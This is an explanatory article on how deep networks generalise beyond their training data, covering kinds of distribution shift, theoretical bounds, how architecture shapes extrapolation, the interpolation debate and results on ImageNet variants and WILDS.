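# Generalisation of deep networks beyond their training data and the reliability of their internal representations

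## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on a collection of examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) are all deep neural networks. Generalisation is a network's ability to give correct outputs for inputs it was not trained on. These inputs can differ from the training examples slightly or in almost every respect, and researchers disagree about how far this ability extends. Much of the disagreement is about what a network learns during training.

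### How training works

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most popular such function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

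activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixel brightnesses and the last layer outputs scores for the possible answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, shows that without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers is algebraically equivalent to a single layer. It suggests thinking of every layer but the last as building a representation of the input, meaning a way of laying out information about it in the activations. The last layer then computes the answer as a weighted sum of that representation.

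A feature is a property of the input that some part of a representation tracks. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) introduce the subject with an imaginary network whose units stand for fur, claws and legs, then warn that real networks do not work like this. Training finds patterns in the data without anyone specifying features by hand, and people later perceive some of those patterns as features.

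The weights usually start out random. The designers choose a loss function, which gives a number for how wrong an output is, and average it over the training examples. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first and computes, for every weight, how much the average loss would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

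new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The computer repeats this many times. Developers first train language models the same way, using the next piece of an existing text as the right answer. They then usually train the models further on answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss, which is possible without learning the rule that produced the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with addition on a clock face, where the numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed value. On a clock with 97 positions, there are 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. A network trained on half of them can reach the same training loss by storing each answer separately, like a lookup table, or by computing the sum in a way that works for every pair.

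### Why an ordinary test set says little about other data

The usual safeguard is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, describes this as the standard practice for decades. The lookup table fails this test because it has no entry for the held-out sums.

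But a random split also means that the training and held-out data come from the same source. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its sickest patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine whose images look recognisably different. That difference is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A classifier that relies on it will score well on held-out images from the same hospital, where the cue still works, but will fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

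In Zhao's notation, the error on new data equals the error on data like the training set plus a term for the change of distribution. An ordinary test set estimates only the first of these. How large the second can get is a theoretical question, and without assumptions about how the old and new data are related, it can be large enough for the model to fail completely.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) add two practical problems in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Developers tend to reuse the same test set while improving a model, so information about the test set leaks into their choices and the score drifts upwards. Once a hospital starts using the model, new images come without confirmed diagnoses, so a decline in performance is hard to notice.

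### Three kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the range of examples a network trained on, with the frequency of each kind. A distribution shift is any difference between it and the data the network meets later. Write x for an input (an X-ray), y for its label (pneumonia or not), and P for probability. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y)

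The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but leaves P(y given x) the same. For example, the second hospital may treat older patients, whose chests look different on average, but an image that indicates pneumonia at one hospital also indicates it at the other. Castro and colleagues point out that a good predictor carries over directly if its training data covered the range of patients it is now used on. It may not carry over to kinds of variation missing from that data.

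**Label shift** changes how common each label is, P(y), but not what inputs with each label look like, P(x given y). Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If half of the patients have pneumonia, nine in ten flags are correct. If only 5% have it, then among 1,000 patients the same classifier flags 45 of the 50 with pneumonia and 95 of the 950 without, so only about a third of its flags are correct. Reweighting the predictions can correct for this shift if the new label frequencies are known.

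**Concept shift** changes P(y given x), the relation between input and label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays: a patchy, hazy pattern that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might get the label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Better image recognition cannot fix this, since the same picture now has a different right answer. The remedy is new labels, or extra information in the input. Hupkes and colleagues give the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a software review and praise in a review of mascara. If the input also states the product, the contradiction disappears. (Confusingly, they use the name "label shift" for what is here called concept shift.)

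Moving a model between hospitals rarely produces only one kind of shift. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) moved a chest X-ray classifier from Stanford's images to another hospital's, where both the equipment and the patient population differed. Castro and colleagues also separate a change of patients from a change of scanner, although both alter the pixels. The distinction seems useful because a grey patch that means disease on one machine may be noise on another, in which case the relation between image and label has changed too. Zhao makes the more general point that calling something a covariate shift assumes P(y given x) has not changed, and this assumption has to be checked.

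### "Out of distribution" when the training data are much of the internet

Researchers call an input or task out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution contains it rarely or not at all. It is fairly clear which inputs and tasks are OOD for a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays, but not for a model trained on a large part of the public web. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed a shift between training and test data without verifying it, often because the developers had kept the training data private.

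Even when a model's training data are public, it can be hard to tell whether they include the test questions. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, could not establish this for OLMo2, a language model with public training data, because the collection was too big to search easily and indirect checks were mostly inconclusive. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes one way to avoid the problem, which is to train a small model from scratch instead of using a large one. The small model was trained on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested on stories with typos.

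CLIP, a 2021 model that learns to match pictures with captions, did unusually well on sketches, paintings and clip art, and many researchers took this as evidence that it generalised from photographs to other styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) estimated that drawings and other renditions made up 8 to 14% of the kind of web data such models train on. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data, but not other images in the same style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore trained one model on 57 million images filtered to contain only photographs, and another on 57 million images picked at random from the unfiltered web data.

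| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches, paintings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Most of the apparent generalisation came from exposure to the test style during training. Some was real, since 17.8% is far above guessing. The distinction may not matter to a user if the training data covers the kinds of input they provide, but it matters a great deal for predicting how a model will handle kinds of input missing from its web training data.

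The position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) argues that out-of-distribution generalisation is a different kind of problem for broadly trained models, and that adjusting the model cannot fully solve it.

### What exactly is new

Since "out of distribution" is so hard to pin down for these models, it helps to state in what respect a test is new.

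- **New inputs.** The task is familiar and the examples look different: an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, a sketch in place of a photograph.
- **New combinations.** Each part occurred in training but not together. A network that has met "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" must work out "jump twice". This is compositional generalisation.
- **Longer or harder problems.** The network trained on sums of up to five digits and now gets twenty.
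- **New tasks.** The rule itself is unfamiliar, and the network has to infer it from instructions or a few examples at the time of the test.

Research on each kind of generalisation has developed separately. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in deliberately obscure languages, traces the work on new combinations to failures that Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023, the work on length to Anil and colleagues in 2022, and the work on new tasks to the ARC-AGI puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) covers a wider range, from fresh samples of the same data to new kinds of data, such as sound in place of images, and finally to general principles.

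Success on one kind of new data is weak evidence of success on another, even within a single task. Boglioni and colleagues trained language models on 128 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. One model, OPT with 30 billion parameters, got 86.0% right on one collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After correcting for accuracy on familiar data, they found no consistent pattern across models. Accuracy on two test sets could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another. They studied only this task and models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the result is a reason to use several tests but doesn't establish a rule for all networks.

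### Two questions about internal features

Test accuracy does not show how a network represents a problem internally. In the clock example, a network that computes sums by a rule may have activations that mirror the circle of numbers, while a lookup table does not need that structure. Whether a network's representation matches the structure of the world in this sense bears directly on generalisation, because two networks with the same score on familiar data can behave differently on unfamiliar data.

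A separate question is whether a researcher's account of the representation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what a feature tracks and how the network uses it, on new inputs as well as old. For example, a researcher might name a unit a pneumonia feature because it responds most strongly to images of diseased lungs. Zhao notes that a feature with a tidy label may have no influence on the behaviour in question, and that a label may fit only the examples that suggested it. Because the account generalises from a sample, it can fail on new inputs, as the network can.

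A researcher can accurately describe how a network represents something even when the representation is bad, and can misinterpret a good one. For example, a researcher might show, correctly and in detail, that the X-ray classifier relies on the look of images from the portable machine instead of signs of disease. Another classifier might represent lung disease well while the researcher thinks that a feature tracking fluid in the lungs tracks pneumonia.

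### What critics and defenders disagree about

Critics and defenders agree that networks trained on narrow data often fail when the data change, but they disagree about what broad training produces. Critics think a network only fills in between examples it has seen, and that more data just leave fewer gaps. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim, that a language model is a statistical interpolator that cannot extrapolate beyond its training data at all. Defenders think sufficiently varied data make a general rule the easier thing to learn. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models trained with a large vocabulary still applied the rule after the experimenters reversed the word associations from training, while models trained with a small vocabulary did not. The two sides also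 disagree about whether failures in small, controlled experiments are evidence about the largest systems.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of the methods trade control against realism. Hupkes and colleagues note that experimenters who generate all their data can measure one aspect of generalisation precisely, while those who compare naturally occurring datasets control neither the data nor how the datasets differ. Studies of internal activity can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it.

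| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | What follows from stated assumptions about old and new data | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Data from new places, times and conditions | How much accuracy falls in practice | Which difference caused the fall |
| Training data that fit more than one rule | Which rule training favours | Whether more varied data would change the preference |
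| Searches for failing inputs | That a failure exists | How often users will meet it |
| Small networks trained from scratch on known rules | Whether the network found the rule, with full knowledge of what was new | Whether large models behave alike |
| Altered versions of familiar problems | Reliance on remembered wording or answers | Whether the alteration also made the problem harder |
| Puzzles designed to be new | Success on rules the model is unlikely to have met | How close the puzzles are to its training data |
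| Open research problems | Success where no known answer existed to copy | How much the solution owes to known methods |
| Probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) | That the information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Interventions on activations | That a change inside alters the output | Whether the altered state would ever arise naturally |
| Comparisons of networks with the same behaviour | How far internal structure can vary behind identical outputs | Whether the variation matters on new data |

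## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and rules that agree on those examples can disagree on everything else. A mathematical guarantee about new data therefore needs an assumption that the training data cannot supply. Some theorems assume a relation between the training inputs and the new ones, while others assume something about the network or the rule that produced the data.

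### Many rules fit the same examples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in 1946 with an invented colour word. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) uses a version in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated, because how complicated a word seems depends on the vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue until that date and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", which sounds just as contrived.

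Aaronson and colleagues give a version for image classifiers. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs. It could also learn a rule that does this when the pixel is red but swaps the two answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent them about equally easily. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, yet the classic theorems of learning theory cannot exclude it, because they assume that new data come from the training distribution. Any explanation has to involve which rules training favours. (Networks tend to favour simple cues, which can be the wrong ones.)

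Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make the same argument with numbers. For any limited range of inputs, infinitely many processes agree within it to any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount outside it. One of their examples pairs the sine function with a polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Between −π and π the two differ by less than 1.1%. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

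A network trained on sine values from the inner range had an average error of 155.9% of the sine's typical size when tested between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3%. Both had the same error on the training range. One of the second network's inputs was the answer itself, so the experiment shows that supplying the right assumption helps, but not that a network can discover it.

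Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on choosing between two candidate processes. Let ε be the typical difference between them on the training range, σ the size of the random noise in the data, and n the number of examples. For at least one of the two candidates, any selection method identifies it correctly with probability at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and 100 examples, the limit is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. With a million examples it is practically 100%, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. It is therefore a result about noisy or scarce data, and it does not apply to the sine experiment, which had no noise.

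Standard selection methods can still fail when the theorem allows success. In 300 trials with sine data, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, chose the periodic candidate in 81.3% and a polynomial in the rest. Testing the candidates on points just outside the training range picked out the periodic candidate every time, but this requires data from outside that range.

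Broad pretraining can also supply an assumption. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9%. When the data came from the polynomial, it again predicted something close to a sine wave, and its error was 99.8%.

### A general bound and why it is loose

The best-known guarantee for shifted data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email (the source) and then given to a new user (the target). Leaving aside sampling error, the bound is

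target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The **source error** is how often the filter is wrong on the kind of email it was trained on.

The **divergence** measures the difference between the two collections of email relative to the type of classifier in use. Any two classifiers of that type disagree on some fraction of source emails and some fraction of target emails. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it requires no labels. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source emails from target emails. The better this classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence.

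The last term, **λ**, is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of the given type can achieve. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, λ is large, and no amount of training on the source alone will produce a good filter. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, which the developer usually lacks.

A filter with 2% source error, a half-divergence of 0.10 and a λ of 0.03 will be wrong on at most 15% of the new user's email. The divergence is often far larger. In the cat and dog example, the ordinary rule and the swapping rule never disagree on the training images and always disagree on images with a yellow pixel. The gap between these disagreement rates is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100%, although any reasonable network would still classify these images well. Aaronson and colleagues point out that differences unrelated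 to the task can raise the divergence to its maximum.

The full theorem adds a term for estimating the divergence from m unlabelled examples of each kind:

4 √((2d log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m)

The VC dimension, d, is a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With d = 1,000, m = 100,000 and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 1.98, which is already above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Large networks generally have a much higher VC dimension than 1,000. Zhao notes that bounds of this kind can be valid but numerically loose.

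### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues try to avoid this problem by ignoring differences that cannot affect the answer. Their inputs consist of n separate features. They assume that the true rule depends on at most k of them, that the learner considers only rules with this property, and that the learned rule fits every training example. They also assume that the features used by the true rule or the learned rule have the same joint distribution in the old and new data. All other features may change in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the new data is then at most ε, provided the number of training examples is at least

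C × ((d + k log n) / ε) × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of rules on k features. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the k log n term.

The theorem also covers the green and grue rules. "Emeralds are green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date, so a learner limited to one feature cannot choose the grue rule. This answers Goodman only if stone and date are the right features, and the theorem takes the list of features as given. A second version assumes that the rule depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs, rather than on individual features.

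A learned rule can fail on new data even when the features in the true rule stay the same. Suppose the correct label is feature 1, and feature 2 is always 0 in training. A rule that outputs feature 1 but flips the answer whenever feature 2 is 1 fits the training data perfectly. If feature 2 is always 1 in the new data, this rule is always wrong. Applying the guarantee to a trained network therefore requires knowing which features the network uses, and an ordinary test set cannot show that.

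The accompanying experiment used a linear model, not a deep network, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from up to 711 columns of census data. The experimenters trained the model on Californians and varied how strongly training penalised the use of many columns. The accuracies below give equal weight to the groups above and below the income threshold.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
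|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The fall in Texas could not be predicted from the California results. The models with more columns also relied on columns whose distributions differed more between the states, as the theory would suggest. But the experimenters compared columns one at a time and did not know which columns the true rule uses, so they could not check the theorem's assumption about joint distributions.

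### How architecture determines what happens outside the data

When the data leave the answer open, the architecture and the training method determine it. The clearest case is a network whose units use the rule max(0, total), known as ReLU. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Suppose it fits x² exactly at x = 0, 1 and 2 with

max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, x − 1)

The slope is 1 between the first two points and 3 between the last two. At x = 1.5 the output is 2.5, close to the true value of 2.25. Beyond x = 2 no unit switches on or off, so the slope stays at 3. At x = 10 the output is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, but the true value is 100.

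More data from the same range hardly helps. With points every 0.1, the last piece has a slope of 3.9 and the output at x = 10 is 35.2. Even if the fit were perfect up to x = 2 and continued along its tangent, the output would reach only 36.

Along any straight line away from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear, but in principle this could happen far from the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that it happens quickly for idealised two-layer networks, which are infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions outside the training range were almost perfectly linear along any direction from the origin, with an R² above 0.99.

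The same property lets ReLU networks extrapolate correctly when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a network learns such a function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction. If one input never varies in training, or takes only positive values, the network may extrapolate wrongly even though the function is linear. They suggest that misleading correlations do harm partly because they leave some directions out of the training data, as when all the camels in a photo collection stand in deserts.

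Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks to x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. A two-layer network with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

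Designers can exploit this by building the nonlinear steps of a solution into the architecture, so that the trained parts have only a linear function left to learn. For example, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network of roads repeatedly adds a road's length to a known distance and takes the minimum over the alternatives. Taking the minimum is the nonlinear step. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way worked on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths absent from training. The designer must already know a good deal about the solution to use this approach.

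Rocha and colleagues limit the claim that networks extrapolate along a straight line to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers (which keep activations within a range). They cite Kang and colleagues, who found on eight datasets that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input.

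### Repeating patterns

Periodic functions are a good test of generalisation because a person who has noticed the repetition can easily continue it. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, to add two repeating sequences of digits position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The sequences had periods from 4 to 14, and the training data excluded the combinations in which both periods were between 8 and 11.

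| Periods in the test | 3 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations left out of training | 29.8% | 57.2% |
| At least one period outside the training range | 22.6% | 32.7% |

The three-layer model scored 94.7% on combinations from training. Narrowing the range of periods while keeping the same number of examples raised its score on left-out combinations to 56.5%, but its score on periods outside the range stayed almost the same, at 22.7%. A transformer trained on sin x between −3π and 3π also failed beyond that range.

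Transformers with rotary position encoding correctly continued a simpler pattern, a single repeating sequence. This encoding represents positions as angles, so that the distance between two positions matters more than where they are. Liu and colleagues use group theory to argue that it cannot represent the more complicated repetition, but they leave attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, out of their argument. The models also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, whereas current language models can write them out.

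Aguilar and colleagues trained networks to predict one of 256 labels that depended only on an item's position within a repeating cycle. When the designer supplied a position code that wrapped round at exactly the right period, the error on later positions was at most 0.2% for a transformer and two other architectures. With the other codes, the error ranged from about 5.5% to 99%. Some of those codes could have represented the right period, but training did not reliably find it.

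### Does a network need the exact rule?

Failures of this kind lead Rocha and colleagues to the sweeping conclusion that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. They mean that the parts and operations of the computation correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves all the relations between them, for every allowed input. A program that multiplies x by itself meets this definition for squaring, but a ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however small its error on the training range.

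Their main evidence is that the criterion correctly predicts when extrapolation succeeds and when it fails. A ReLU network trained on |x| over a range that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. They also discuss a system by Evans and Grefenstette that uses gradient descent to search for a logical program and then runs only the program. Trained on the integers 0 to 6, it worked on integers of any size.

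The criterion looks much too strict as an account of what works in practice. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to the orbital periods of planets close to their stars and tested them on planets further out. A network given the raw distances and stellar masses had an error of 79.0%. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, with exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 where Kepler's third law has 1.5 and −0.5. The fit's constants were slightly wrong, and even its structure was only approximate, since Kepler's law leaves out the planet's own mass.

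A case from medicine is harder to reconcile with the criterion, because networks that nobody would call structurally equivalent to the biology of tumours still scored well on images from a hospital they had not trained on. A network that detects tumours in stained tissue scored 0.998 on images from the hospitals it trained on and 0.754 on images from another hospital. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the score at the other hospital to 0.984, and a cruder correction that standardised each image's colour channels raised it to 0.987.

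A slightly wrong assumption can still reduce error. In another of their experiments, on a periodic function of several inputs, the error outside the training range was 0.008 with the correct frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 with no periodic inputs. With four interacting inputs, however, supplying the periodic form for only some of them gave errors of 0.503 to 0.599, higher than the 0.353 from supplying it for none.

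Rocha and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their criterion concerns what a system computes, not its score. They add that a counterexample would have to show agreement that stays exact under a shift chosen by an adversary. This protects the claim by narrowing it. If "generalises" means "is exactly right on every allowed input", it is unsurprising that an approximation does not generalise.

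Exactness matters for long chains of computation. If each step multiplies the incoming error by 1.5, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.33 after 20 steps. If the steps do not enlarge errors but each adds a new one of 0.0001, the total after 20 steps is at most 0.002, which is usually harmless. A classifier can tolerate still larger errors, because its score only has to fall on the right side of a threshold.

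### Do networks "only interpolate"?

Whether the critics are right that networks only interpolate depends on what "interpolate" and "extrapolate" mean. On a common geometric definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolates when it lies outside. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that the critics' claim is false on this definition.

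In high dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is roughly 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and more than 10^115 for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already explained that this happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) likewise finds that the number of points must grow at least exponentially with dimension.

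The same happens inside a network. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 activations that a trained image classifier computes before its answer and selected some of them at random. With 10 activations, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. Since such classifiers are accurate on these test images, they concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

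Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that activations vary along far fewer dimensions than the number of units suggests. For example, two units may respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different value. As the quantity changes, the pair of activations traces a curve. A value halfway between those of two training examples gives a point on the curve but off the straight line between the examples, so the point falls outside their convex hull even though the value lies between theirs.

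To find the underlying dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress 128 activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that methods for reducing dimensions can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but several popular methods showed many of them there. Bonnasse-Gahot's check that the classifier still works partly addresses this concern, but it does not show that the compression preserved the hull. The experiments also covered only small networks and two simple image collections.

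Bonnasse-Gahot eventually rejected the hull as well. A test image's closeness to the training images predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull, especially in the better networks. The claim that networks only interpolate is therefore wrong if interpolation means staying inside the hull of the raw data, since even an ordinary held-out photograph falls outside it. If interpolation means doing well only near familiar examples, the claim is about how fast accuracy falls with distance from those examples, which has to be tested by experiment.

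## Tests on data from new places, times and conditions

Researchers measure how quickly accuracy falls as data become less like the training data by collecting images that differ from it in a known way and running existing classifiers on them. Most of the early tests were variations on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories that was the main benchmark for image recognition for most of the 2010s.

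### Collecting the same test set twice

The mildest change is a new test set built in the same way as the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the website that had supplied most of the original ones. They chose images uploaded in a similar period and had crowdworkers check the labels under the original instructions. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new set, ImageNetV2, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

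Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point. Nor can the reuse of test sets that Castro and colleagues warn about. If years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new photographs. They had tried hard to copy the original test set but had accidentally made a slightly harder one, which lowered the best classifier's accuracy by about as much as classifiers had improved in five years.

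Other test sets change something on purpose. The table gives the scores of one version of CLIP, the model trained on captioned web pictures, from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* This version scored 63.4% on ImageNet itself.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 56.0% |
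| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions of 200 categories | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a standard classifier had got wrong | 31.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because choosing among 200 categories is easier than choosing among 1,000. Another test set, ImageNet-C, contains ordinary photographs digitally damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, snow and frost, at five strengths each.

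WILDS, a later collection, uses shifts that arise in practical uses of image recognition. In FMoW, classifiers are trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. In iWildCam, they identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations. In Camelyon17, they detect tumours in tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data.

### Accuracy on the line

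Recht and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted the new score of almost any classifier from its old one, in percentage points:

ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test whether this regularity holds more widely. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1 and stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the points for different models lay close to a straight line. A linear fit explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on FMoW. On iWildCam, it explained 88% for pretrained models but only 54% for models trained from scratch.

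On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same line as deep networks. Nothing in the theory predicts this. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits the gap between the two error rates, but the models could scatter in any pattern within that limit.

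The line also gives a way to tell whether a model copes with the shift unusually well or is just a better classifier in general. Its effective robustness is

accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary test accuracy

ResNet-152, a network trained on ImageNet, scored 78.3% on the original test set. The formula predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on ImageNetV2, and the network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. The version of CLIP in the table scored 56.0% against a prediction of 50.2%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. But ResNet-152 classified more of the new photographs correctly. High effective robustness means losing less accuracy than the formula predicts, so accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who only wants the fewest errors.

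### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found some clear exceptions, the most striking on Camelyon17. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from 50% accuracy, equivalent to guessing, to 95% on tissue from the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and randomly altering the training images only reduced it.

In some cases, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and slightly lowered it at the new one. To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained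 sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. This made the trade-off much clearer, though not for every network.

Relying on a shortcut can raise a model's accuracy at the training hospitals while lowering it at a new one. This would happen if, for example, a purple tint were associated with tumours at the training hospitals but with healthy tissue at the new one.

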